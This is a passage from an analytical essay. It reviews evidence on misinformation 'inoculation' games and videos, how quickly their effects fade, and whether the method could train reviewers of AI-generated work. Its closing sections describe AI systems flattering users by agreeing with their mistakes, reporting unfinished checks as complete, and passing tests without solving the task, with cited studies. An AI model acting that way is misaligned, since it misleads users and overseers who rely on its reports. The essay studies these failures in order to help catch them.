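Seabrooke and colleagues also report signal detection results for other experiments, including Roozenbeek and colleagues' experiment with real social media posts. There, discrimination hardly changed (d = 0.02), while response bias shifted by 0.37. However, the test included only two real news posts, so it may have measured discrimination poorly.

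In a larger experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024), with 2,558 participants, one group played *Bad News* without extra exercises. Their discrimination did not improve (d = −0.05, not significant), but they became more suspicious (d = 0.35).

By contrast, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) found that the average AUC among 516 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19 rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues call this effect negligible because the reported d is only 0.06. That seems a little harsh, since a smaller rise in the first large study, from 0.88 to 0.91, gave a d of 0.17. But the Swedish study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from taking the test twice.

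### The defenders' pooled analysis

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without increasing response bias.

The analysis used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the results of all the experiments together. It assumes that the effects differ between experiments but come from a common distribution. A small or noisy experiment therefore has less influence on the overall estimate, and its own estimate moves closer to the average. Together, the experiments can give clear evidence of small gains that no single experiment could confirm.

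In the critics' table, the AUC rose slightly in nearly every comparison, which fits the first half of this finding. But response bias also rose in nearly every comparison, which doesn't fit the second half. Either the experiments that Simchon and colleagues added had different results from the older ones, or the two analyses treat response bias differently.

The improvement may also be consistent but small, since an analysis of 37,025 people can detect gains too small to matter in practice. The earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues put the gain in telling credible from misleading information at d = 0.20, but it covered texts and videos as well as games. When Seabrooke and colleagues looked only at the studies included in both that meta-analysis and the critics' reanalysis, they found that inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news, as the critics would expect.

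In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises the defenders' open data, open code and preregistration, and says their result moved him towards thinking inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the false headlines in those experiments share an unrealistic feature that gives them away, training could help people spot it in every experiment but be of little use elsewhere. The 33 experiments would then be much weaker evidence than 33 independent ones.

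This doubt also applies to the 2023 reanalysis, which used the same group's data. The Victoria replications are more independent, but they are few and their samples were small.

### Manipulative headlines are not always false

The two sides also seem to ask different questions. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ask whether people can tell true news from fake news. Simchon and colleagues write about telling credible content from manipulative content, and reliable news from unreliable news. In the experiments, players of *Bad News* rated how reliable each item was, while players of *Go Viral!* rated how manipulative it was.

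Because a headline can be manipulative but true, or neutral in tone but false, the choice of test headlines can determine whether the same lesson appears to make players more discerning or just more suspicious.

Imagine a player who learns to notice emotional language. Before the game, the player calls half of all emotional headlines false, and afterwards 80 per cent of them. The player calls 20 per cent of neutral headlines false throughout. The outcome depends on which headlines are emotional:

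| Headlines in the test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the false ones are emotional, none of the true ones | 50% → 80% | 20% → 20% | 0.84 → 1.68 |
| Half of the false ones and half of the true ones are emotional | 35% → 50% | 35% → 50% | 0 → 0 |

Although the player has had the same lesson and learned the same things in both cases, their ability to tell true headlines from false ones doubles on the first test, while on the second they are only more willing to call headlines false.

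Real news probably falls between these extremes. Seabrooke and colleagues cite Hart and colleagues (2020), who found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. Polarisation is one of the six techniques in *Bad News*, so a player who treats it as a sign of fake news will reject some accurate reporting.

The main video experiments resemble the first test, because they compared manipulative posts with neutral versions of the same posts. People got better at recognising manipulation techniques, but the results don't show whether they also got better at recognising falsehoods.

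Experiments on *Bad News* usually compare fake posts that use the taught techniques with a few pieces of ordinary real news. This comparison should favour the game, since real news is less likely to use those techniques. Yet players' ability to tell real from fake barely changed in the first randomised trial, where the fake posts did illustrate the techniques, so the choice of headlines can't fully explain the result.

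In the experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues where the false headlines used none of the taught techniques, participants got slightly better at telling true from false headlines in one set (d = 0.13) but showed no detectable improvement in the other (d = 0.05).

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the game might not improve discrimination. First, it covers little of what makes news trustworthy, and discrimination requires recognising true items as well as false ones. Second, it teaches explicit rules, while people without training already judge headlines fairly well by intuition. In one study, untrained people did better than chance even though they said they were mostly guessing. If people judge headlines mainly by intuition, practice with feedback might help more than rules.

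### Two other pooled analyses

The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual participants' data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. It concluded that inoculation made people more likely to judge information false but did not improve their ability to tell true information from false, which supports the critics.

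Inoculation changed d′ by an estimated 0.002 (plausible range −0.127 to 0.144), according to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*. The cut-off moved by 0.104 towards calling things false (range 0.008 to 0.212). For the invented player at the start of this section, that shift would mean catching about four more of every 100 false headlines and wrongly rejecting about three more of every 100 true ones. Even the largest plausible gain in d′ would be modest, with the player catching about two more false headlines per 100 and wrongly rejecting about two fewer true ones.

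Financial incentives raised d′ by about 0.20 without moving the cut-off. So the method can detect an improvement in discrimination when there is one.

However, only 729 inoculated people contributed to the estimate for inoculation. The researchers also treated ratings at the midpoint of a scale as missing and excluded people with missing values, which removed about 28 per cent of participants. *Bad News* experiments use seven-point scales, which have a midpoint, so this may have removed undecided players in particular. Some of the data also came from *Bad News* experiments that reused the earlier studies' headlines, so the preprint's analysis is independent but its material is only partly so.

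Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, presented early results from another meta-analysis of this kind. By June 2025 it covered 13 experiments on methods such as warning labels and media literacy lessons, but none on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such methods help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical.

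Their earlier work on untrained people pooled 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, usually by a wide margin. In 203 of the results, they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. So people already err slightly towards disbelief, and a game that adds suspicion pushes them further in that direction.

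### What can be concluded about the games

Games like *Bad News* make people more suspicious of false headlines, but in most experiments that measured both, this change came more from general suspicion than from getting better at telling true from false. A small improvement in telling them apart is still plausible, because it would fit the defenders' pooled analysis, the slight rises in the critics' own table and the range in the preprint. A large improvement would not fit most of these results. Only one study found one, and another team did not find it when they repeated the study with the headlines in both orders.

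The evidence is stronger for videos, because the main video experiments included a neutral version of every manipulative post. No comparable evidence exists for the games. To get it, researchers would need dozens of unfamiliar headlines, with the taught techniques appearing in both true and false ones. They would also need a better control than *Tetris*, which differs from *Bad News* in many ways besides the lesson. Seabrooke and colleagues propose a control group that plays a similar game with the same misinformation but no training in how to spot it.

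## How fast does the protection fade, and what do booster sessions restore?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of the lesson. Someone who checks AI-generated work would need it weeks later, on documents that nobody has marked as suspicious. After a single game of *Bad News*, the effect on ratings of fake headlines shrinks by about two thirds in nine days. A repeat session clearly refreshes people's memory of the lesson, but whether it helps them spot more manipulation is much less certain.

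### Three months with tests, two months without

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, followed *Bad News* players for up to three months. Two of their experiments began like the first randomised trial of the game, with *Tetris* for the control group and a test before and after playing. In one, participants then took three more tests, the last of them three months after the game. In the other they took only one more, two months after the game. The researchers' *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2020) give these average reliability ratings for fake posts, out of 7:

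| Group | Before playing | Straight after | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested repeatedly, *Bad News* | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 (three months) |
| Tested repeatedly, *Tetris* | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 (three months) |
| Tested once more, *Bad News* | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 (two months) |
| Tested once more, *Tetris* | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 (two months) |

With repeated testing, the effect did not fade over three months. Ratings in the *Bad News* group had fallen by 0.53 points more than in the *Tetris* group both straight after the game and at the end. Without the extra tests, the difference shrank over two months from about 0.43 points to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. Players in that experiment also went back to trusting three real headlines about as much as they had before the game (4.62 before, 4.23 straight after, 4.60 at the end), so some of what wore off was probably general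 suspicion.

Players who took several tests might have kept their ratings low by remembering their earlier answers to the same posts rather than the lesson. To check, Maertens and colleagues ran a third experiment in which 87 people rated six fake posts before and after the game, and six different ones a week later. The average rating was 3.48 before the game, 2.83 straight after and 2.79 a week later, so remembered answers cannot explain why ratings stayed low, at least over a week.

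However, participants weren't randomly assigned to the repeated tests, and the two experiments recruited different people. In the two-month experiment, nearly everyone who gave their age was under 25, and 43 per cent of participants dropped out, compared with 22 per cent in the three-month one. Only 54 *Bad News* players remained after two months. Those who stayed also followed the news more closely than the group that started. The contrast therefore suggests, but can't prove, that testing preserves the effect.

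In a later summary of this work, Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote that the effect lasts up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders or "booster shots". The reminders in the three-month experiment were the tests themselves.

### Why a test can act as a booster

To rate a new post, a player has to recall the techniques from the game and check the post for them. Recalling a lesson tends to fix it in memory, so testing what players remember can also help them remember it.

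In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) report a study of 503 people in which some participants rated social media posts right after watching an inoculation video, while others rated none until 48 hours later. At 48 hours, people who had taken the immediate test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), while those who had not taken it did no better than the control group (d = 0.01). The researchers got very similar results with a game and 673 people, and found that the immediate test had improved players' memory of the lesson.

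Researchers have to test people at the start to learn how large the initial effect is, but that test slows the fading. Results from people who took an early test will therefore overstate how long the lesson lasts for someone who plays the game at home and isn't tested. Researchers can avoid this by testing each person only once, with a separate group for each delay.

This finding is more welcome for an employer, because rating examples at the end of a lesson takes only a few minutes. But one test does not seem to preserve the protection for long. The *Bad News* players in the two-month experiment also rated posts straight after the game, and they still lost most of their advantage.

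### Texts, games and videos over a month

In 2025, Maertens and colleagues published a larger follow-up of five experiments with 11,759 Americans. One experiment used a text about the misleading climate petition, one used *Bad News*, and three used the video about emotional language. In the text and game experiments, separate groups of trained people took the test on the day of the lesson, about a week later, or about a month later.

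The table compares people who had one lesson with people who had none. A positive effect size (d) means the lesson helped, and the brackets show the 95 per cent range.

| Lesson | Same day | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | No significant effect |
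| 30-second video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | No test | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the formats, because each experiment measured something different. *Bad News* players rated the reliability of fake posts. Video viewers rated how manipulative posts were, and their score was the difference between their ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer warned against treating this score as a measure of spotting misinformation, since truthful posts can be manipulative too.

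The text had the easiest test. Participants read the misleading petition, then immediately estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. The average estimate fell from 84 to 80 per cent among people who had not read the lesson, and rose from 85 to 92 per cent among those who had read it first. The correct answer is 97 per cent, and the lesson included a message about the scientific consensus, so people could do well just by remembering the figure. The lesson had also refuted the petition itself, and a falsehood that had already been refuted was the easiest case in McGuire's experiment too. *Bad News* players, like reviewers of AI-generated work, had to apply a general lesson to new material.

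At nine days, the effect of *Bad News* just missed statistical significance, but it may not have disappeared. The estimate of 0.24 is about the same as the video's 0.23 at 29 days, which was significant because the video experiment had more people, about 444 per group. The *Bad News* experiment averaged 135 per group instead of the planned 220. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a medium one. The Bayes factor is also inconclusive, since the data fit "no effect" only about 1.4 times as well as "some effect".

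The fall itself is much better established, because the ranges for the day of the game and for nine days later do not overlap. By day 29, the test for any difference between players, boosted players and the control group was also not significant (p = 0.07). Maertens and colleagues call this result inconclusive. They removed phrases such as "on the border of significance" from an earlier draft after the reviewer asked them to stop reading trends into nonsignificant results.

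### The forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who studied his own memory in the 1880s, found that people forget most soon after learning and then more slowly. Maertens and colleagues think that inoculation fades in the same way, and compare it to exponential decay:

d(t) = d(0) × e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of days since the lesson and k sets how fast the effect fades. Under this formula, the effect shrinks by the same fraction every day. The effect of the text fell from 0.74 to 0.38 in eight days, which gives a k of about 0.08, or a loss of roughly 8 per cent a day. At that rate, the effect would have been about 0.07 by day 29. The estimate was 0.28, and 0.07 lies just outside its range. So the loss probably slows more than the formula implies, and what remains after the first week or so may last for some time. But three measurements are too few to settle the shape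 of the curve.

These results count against McGuire's guess that protection grows for a while before it fades. The text experiment had no test between the first day and the eighth, so it could have missed a short rise. But the people in Capewell and colleagues' study who skipped the immediate test showed no sign of a rise after 48 hours.

In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) tried to measure day by day how the effect fades. They used *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, and tested each person once, on a random day in the month after playing. The effect was 0.76 in the first ten days, 0.28 in the next ten and 0.31 in the last ten, and only the first figure was significant. This pattern is expected, but the estimates are very rough. The 0.76 figure comes from comparing about 46 people and has a range of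 0.04 to 1.47. This version of the game also ended with a short exercise in which players judged headlines and learned whether they were right, so all players had rehearsed the lesson.

### How long do the videos last?

The abstract and discussion of the 2025 paper by Maertens and colleagues differ on how long the protection lasts. According to the abstract, texts and videos can remain effective for a month, while games fade faster. In the discussion, they write that the effects of both games and videos lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

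The most likely explanation is that some viewers had taken an early test and others had not. The video figures in the table come from the last of the five experiments, in which everyone rated posts on the day of the video and again at 29 days. In an earlier experiment, one group rated posts on the day of the video and a different group two weeks later, so the second group had no chance to rehearse. Maertens and colleagues cite this contrast when they list quizzes among the boosters that worked. The 0.23 at 29 days is therefore the effect of a video followed by a test, and the video alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

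The earlier experiment also compared the 30-second video with a full version of 1 minute 48 seconds. The short one worked about as well, and Maertens and colleagues conclude that boosters are a better use of trainers' effort than longer lessons.

Even a month of protection is not very long. One of the journal's reviewers objected to "long-term" in the paper's title, arguing that nobody would call a vaccine long-term if it worked for 30 days. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use the term for anything beyond a few seconds. They kept the title but added a warning that psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

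### What a second session adds

A booster in these experiments is a second session eight or nine days after the first. Participants who had read the text read the same page again. Those who had played *Bad News* played a five-minute version in which they picked three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario.

The last video experiment compared three boosters. One group saw the original video again. Another saw a "memory" video, which explained again how emotional language misleads people but left out the warnings and emotional music. A third group saw a "threat" video, which had the warnings and music but no explanation.

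Whether the boosters worked depends on the comparison group. People who had two sessions usually did better than people who had none, but so did many people who had only one. A trainer who has already given the first lesson needs to compare two sessions with one to see what the second adds. The table shows both comparisons at 29 days, along with the effect on a quiz about the lesson's content.

| Second session | Detection or belief, compared with no lesson | Detection or belief, compared with one lesson | Memory, compared with one lesson |
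|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 0.48 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.74 |
| Short *Bad News* game | Not significant | No reliable gain | 0.54 |
| Memory video | 0.44 | About 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Same video again | 0.25 | About 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Threat video | 0.26 | About 0.03 | 0.10 (not significant) |

For the videos, Maertens and colleagues compared memory and motivation, but not detection, between the groups that had a booster and the group that had only one lesson. The three figures marked "about" are differences between published effects, each measured from the single video's effect of 0.23.

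By this reckoning, the memory video is the only booster with good evidence that it improves detection. People who saw it scored about 0.30 points higher than people who had seen only the first video, on a score based on seven-point ratings. I roughly calculate from the published results that this gap is about three times its standard error, so a direct test would probably confirm it. The effect of 0.44 is larger than the first video's effect on the day people watched it. Repeating the original video added almost nothing to detection, and neither did the threat video.

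The gain from a second reading of the text is more doubtful. The range for the difference, 0.02 to 0.37, excludes zero, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). The final test also came 21 days after the last reading for people who had read the text twice, but 29 days after it for people who had read it once, so some of the difference may come from having read it more recently. To find out whether two readings are better than one, researchers would have to test both groups the same number of days after their last reading.

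For *Bad News*, boosted players remembered the game much better than players who had one session, but there was no reliable sign that they rated fake posts any lower. Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that boosters consistently helped to restore the effects, and cite the second game as one example, but their results do not support this for *Bad News*.

The *Bad Vaxx* trial had a similar result. People who played the game twice did better than people who played only *Tetris*, with an effect of 0.43 in days 11 to 20 and 1.13 in days 21 to 30. The later figure is probably inflated by chance, because it is larger than the effect of playing once in the first ten days and its range is wide (0.34 to 1.93). People who played twice did not do significantly better than people who played once in either period (0.15 and 0.82).

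The researchers also tried to spread the lesson without a second session by asking *Bad Vaxx* players to write a message that would protect someone else from misinformation, then showing these messages to people who had not played. Many of the messages gave generic advice such as checking sources, and their effect was small and not significant (d = 0.13, range −0.13 to 0.39). An employer who trains half of a team therefore has little reason to expect the other half to learn the lesson from a colleague's email.

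### Does memory explain the results?

Maertens and colleagues explain fading with the memory-motivation model, first set out in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. In this model, the motivation that comes from a sense of threat mainly helps people learn and remember the lesson, and how much they remember determines how long the protection lasts. A booster should therefore work by refreshing memory.

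The researchers measured memory with a quiz about the lesson. People who had seen the video, for instance, had to recall its example of emotional language in headlines, such as changing "serious accident" to "horrific accident". The researchers measured motivation by asking people how much they agreed with statements, for example that the subject motivated them to resist misinformation.

They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a lesson's effect passes through an intermediate step. Memory was the strongest predictor in all three formats. Motivation mattered less, and for *Bad News* its only significant link was with memory.

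This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the researchers could randomly assign the lessons but not how well people remembered them. A person who pays close attention, or is good at tests in general, will tend to do well on both the quiz and the ratings, even if remembering the lesson doesn't help with the ratings. The quizzes were also imprecise. Their internal consistency, a measure of how strongly answers to different questions correlate, was 0.57 for the text and the video and 0.66 for the game, while psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

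Boosters provide a better test of the model because the researchers assigned them at random, and the results do not fit it very well. Seeing the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory video did, yet only the memory video seems to have improved detection. The second *Bad News* game also improved memory without a reliable gain in detection. This may be because the quiz tests memory of the lesson, and a person can remember the "horrific accident" example without thinking of it when they see a new headline.

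The threat video failed to raise motivation (d = 0.02), so we can't learn much from it about motivation's effects. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the video could have worked, because people who feel threatened also need some content to think about.

Capewell and colleagues' experiments support a role for memory more directly, since they varied whether people took an immediate test. But rating posts also gives people practice at applying the lesson, which may matter as much as memory. A reminder of the main points should be enough for reviewers if memory matters most, but trainers need to give them new examples to judge if practice does.

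### Who came back for the later tests

All these follow-ups depended on people returning, and many did not. In the text experiment, 24 per cent of those due back after ten days and 48 per cent of those due back after 30 days were missing from the results. For *Bad News* the figures were 33 and 47 per cent. In the last video experiment, which required three sessions, the sample shrank from 5,703 people to 2,220.

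In each of the 2025 experiments, dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups. This makes the comparisons between groups reasonably fair, though different kinds of people may have left each one. The people who stayed may not be typical. The researchers recruited all three video samples to match the ages of the American population, but the average age in the final sample was 53 in the last experiment, compared with 46 in the two earlier ones. People who complete three surveys in a month may also be more conscientious than average, and may remember more. A booster session that an employer requires staff to attend would include the kind of people who dropped out of these experiments.

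### Five months on Instagram

A recent study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, seems to contradict all of this. It reports that a 19-second video's effect was just as large after five months. With funding from Jigsaw, researchers including van der Linden and Roozenbeek showed the video as an advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

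Between one and ten days later, the researchers sent users a poll asking whether one made-up headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of 403 people who had watched the video, 59.6 per cent chose fearmongering, the correct answer, compared with 38.2 per cent of 403 people in a control group, a difference of 21 points. In another poll five months later, 66.4 per cent of 244 people from the video group answered correctly, compared with 44.0 per cent of 432 from the control group, a difference of 22 points.

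The control group's 38 per cent is strangely low, since people who know nothing about either technique should get a two-option question right half of the time. Something about the question must have drawn them towards the wrong answer. Perhaps they took "false dilemma" to mean that the headline was false. If so, a video that showed what emotional manipulation looks like could produce a large gain by clearing up that confusion. The people who watched it still scored only about 10 points above chance.

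A more serious problem is that the two groups may not be comparable. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers used people born in April, July or October as the control group. This is a sensible substitute, because birth month should have nothing to do with the ability to spot manipulation. But in the video group they polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12 per cent of the users it reached, and they did not filter the control group in this way. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the YouTube test, because people who chose to watch may already have been more interested in the subject and better at answering the question.

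Fewer than 1 per cent of users in either group answered the poll, and the response rate was more than twice as high in the video group (0.85 against 0.34 per cent). The researchers think it unlikely that the same people answered both polls, so the study compared two samples from each group rather than tracking individuals' memory over time.

The researchers suggest that the effect lasted because a single technique is easier to remember than the six in *Bad News*. This may be part of the reason, but the video in the 2025 experiments also taught a single technique, and its effect seems to have faded within two weeks when viewers took no early test. An initial difference between the groups would better explain why the effect lasted. What people learn from a 19-second video should fade over five months, but if the video group was already more interested in manipulation, it would probably still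 be more interested five months later.

The researchers could have avoided this by polling everyone in the eligible birth months, whether or not they had watched. But only 12 per cent watched, so a real gain of 21 points among viewers would have appeared as a gain of about 2.6 points overall. Detecting a difference that small would take 5,000 to 6,000 answers per group, and the researchers had 403.

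## Are AI errors enough like manipulation techniques for the method to carry over?

AI errors resemble manipulation techniques in that the same kinds turn up on every topic. But most kinds of AI error leave no visible sign in the text. A player of *Bad News* can find the alarming word or the doctored username in the post itself, whereas an invented reference has an author, a title and a year like any real one. A lesson for reviewers would therefore have to teach them what to check, while the prebunking experiments mostly tested whether people could spot signs in the material they were shown.

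### Komissarov's proposal

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues for carrying the method over. He is a bioinformatics researcher at Neapolis University in Cyprus who also teaches courses on using AI, and he thinks people learn to judge AI output by meeting its failures under guidance. He expects learners to go through a cycle that starts with enthusiasm, when they are impressed and accept whatever the AI system produces. Disillusionment follows when a failure harms them, for example when they submit work with an invented citation. He compares this experience to the weakened virus in a vaccine. The cycle ends in calibration, when learners decide case by case whether to accept an output, verify it or pass it to a human expert.

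He illustrates the cycle with two students from a course he taught to 57 people in autumn 2025. One, an experienced programmer, let an AI system design a whole application. The code compiled, but during a live demonstration it gave wrong results on an unusual input, with no error message. The student called this "humiliating" and from then on designed the structure alone, wrote tests for it and used AI only for individual functions. The other student asked an AI system for feedback on a statistical method and got lavish praise, although the design had a basic error that a classmate saw at once. That student now asks the AI system what is wrong with an approach before asking whether it is good.

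Komissarov calls the application to AI "empirically untested". His course had no control group, and he made his observations informally while knowing what the theory predicted. He also doubts that a 90-second video or a short game would be enough, because his students seemed to need longer experience. He writes that a proper test would randomly assign people to guided failures, ordinary instruction or no lesson, and look at their actual decisions some time later.

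Komissarov's reading of McGuire is open to question. He claims that students who have only heard about invented citations are less resistant than students who have fallen for one, and he likens hearing about them to McGuire's supportive arguments. But a warning that AI systems invent citations is closer to a forewarning, which is part of inoculation. Nobody fooled McGuire's students, either, so his results give no reason to think that people must experience a failure themselves to learn from it. Inoculation also uses weakened attacks, and a humiliating failure in front of a class is rather strong by comparison.

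### Six kinds of failure and what gives them away

The examples in this table are invented. Each kind of error can occur with any model and on almost any subject, unlike the weak spots specific to one model.

| Failure type | Example | Visible in the output? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A market report cites a survey that nobody ran | No | Looking up the source |
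| Agreement with the user's mistake | A manager blames poor sales on a price rise, and the AI's analysis confirms it, though prices never rose | Rarely | Going back to the data |
| Unfinished work reported as done | A summary claims to cover 40 files, but the AI system opened 12 | No | Opening the files, or a log of the system's actions |
| Test passed without the task being solved | Code gives the right answer for the three inputs in the test and for no others | Sometimes, to someone who reads code | Running it on new inputs |
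| Silent omission | A summary of a drug trial leaves out the side effects | No | Reading the original |
| Confident error in reasoning | A price rises by 10 per cent, then falls by 10 per cent, and a report says it is back where it started | Often, with some work | Redoing the sum |

Invented sources are the best-documented AI error. A team at Columbia University led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published since January 2023 and found 4,046 whose titles did not appear in any of four large databases. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, these references fit the subject of the paper, follow the correct format and name real researchers. The team suspects that language models are the main cause but does not rule out others, such as businesses that sell fake papers.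 The cause is clearer in a case described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, in which researchers at a Korean state institute withdrew a paper because AI had made up eleven of its references.

Any reader can find false references by searching for their titles, as Topaz's team did. Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* quotes Topaz as saying that a doctor "has no way of knowing" that the cited evidence does not exist, but this is true only of a doctor who reads the page without searching.

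Confirming that a source exists isn't always enough, though. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about things that do not exist, including a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels. Gemini, Google's chatbot, described the summit and its results, and cited credible but unrelated sources. A reviewer would have had to read the sources to find the problem.

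Users have trouble noticing when an AI agrees with their mistakes. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine learning programs. One was designed to go along with the students' misconceptions and the other to correct them. Students did worse with the agreeable one, yet 71 per cent noticed no difference between the two.

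Chatbots can also repeat users' errors without being set up to. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by usefulness in survival scenarios and then discuss the rankings with GPT-4o. The more errors people made in their first ranking, the more errors the model's advice contained, and a short lesson on the problem did not stop this. The researchers think part of the effect may just be the model reusing words already in the conversation.

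A reviewer is in a worse position than these users because the finished document often doesn't show what the user typed. Even a full transcript would not be enough to tell whether the AI system was wrong to agree, since it also agrees with users who are right.

The closest documented case to unfinished work reported as done is in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025). The researchers planted errors in a table of data taken from ten sources and had an AI system check it. The system passed nine of the ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also missed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and gave page numbers as if it had found the data there. The output doesn't show whether the system skipped the check or did it badly, and the reviewer has to open the pages in either case.

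In the case of Komissarov's programmer, the program compiled but failed on an input that nobody had tried. It passed a test without solving the task, though compiling is a very weak test. A reviewer who can program might spot a cruder shortcut, such as expected answers typed directly into the code, just by reading it.

An omission is almost invisible to a reader who doesn't already know what is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned an AI system about their own papers. One asked how the team had tested its microphones before use. The answer correctly named all four measurements but left out the calibration settings, equipment and test conditions that a reader needs to interpret them. In a later part of the study, eight of ten scientists noticed without prompting that answers had missed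 a paper's main point. They could because they knew the papers, and one worried that other readers would not know anything was missing.

Errors in reasoning come closest to manipulation techniques, because a careful reader can sometimes catch them without looking anything up. One chatbot in Oliveira and colleagues' study, asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May, recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms have usually finished by then. But a wrong explanation can be internally consistent. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, the AI system's explanation of how a diffractive optic works listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle the device is named after. A reader who knows no physics might see nothing odd in the answer.

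Employers can also leave many of the visible errors to software. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a language model with people at extracting data from ultrasound reports. The model's mistakes in dates and numbers were mostly mechanical, and simple rules could find them. It was less accurate on categories (about 77 per cent) and free text (about 80 per cent). Its mistakes there were well formed, so someone had to check them against the original report. If software removes the visible errors, reviewers are left with the ones that lessons in spotting signs do least to help them catch.

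AI reviewers have a similar difficulty. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models that checked another model's work caught 35 to 58 per cent of factual errors but only 9 to 31 per cent of errors that depended on the context in which people would use the work.

### Can a lesson help when there is nothing to see?

The best reply to these objections is that knowing about a type of error can prompt the right check. Someone who knows that AI systems invent references has a reason to look up even those that seem normal.

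Martin-Boyle and colleagues have some evidence for this. Ten scientists first read the AI system's answers about their own papers and commented freely, then went through the answers again with a list of questions about particular kinds of error. In the first round, only one scientist noticed false citation details, by spotting a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight found such details according to the paper's table, though only five appear in its text.

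This evidence is encouraging but weak. There was no control group, so some scientists may have found the errors because they looked a second time. The answers came from an older, fairly small model that made many mistakes. The researchers also don't report how often the list led people to object to something correct. And the scientists had the questions in front of them, whereas a trained reviewer would have to remember the lesson without a prompt. Wang and colleagues saw this difficulty in their mock feeds. The result therefore supports giving reviewers a checklist more directly than training them.

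The list also added little for errors the scientists could already see. All ten had noticed misinterpretations of their papers before they got the list.

Knowing what type of error to look for saves reviewers much more work for some types than for others. A reviewer looking for invented sources can go straight to the references and quickly check each one. Omissions have no particular place in the text to check, so the only thorough method is to read the original, which the AI summary was supposed to spare the reviewer. Lessons on invented sources and untested code therefore look more promising than lessons on omissions.

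### Other places where the analogy strains

A propagandist chooses a technique because it persuades. AI errors need no such intent, and Komissarov describes them as a by-product of systems that developers have optimised for users' approval. Intent helps to explain why manipulation is visible, even though a player of *Bad News* can recognise a false dilemma without knowing why someone wrote it. Emotional language only works if people read it, so the manipulator cannot hide it. An AI error doesn't have to persuade anyone, so it may leave no visible sign. Impersonation is the exception among the game's six techniques, because it works by looking genuine. It is also the nearest equivalent to an invented source, although a player can sometimes detect it from an altered username.

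Another difficulty is that most AI output may be sound. The tests of *Bad News* contained mainly false headlines, but in Topaz's audit only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. The rate in AI-written text must be higher, because many of the audited papers probably involved no AI. Still, a reviewer who looks up every reference for weeks and finds them all real may well stop. Komissarov teaches his students to match their effort to the stakes, so they accept a birthday poem as it is and pass a contract clause to an expert. This makes the work manageable, but it doesn't help anyone find errors in documents they have judged low-risk.

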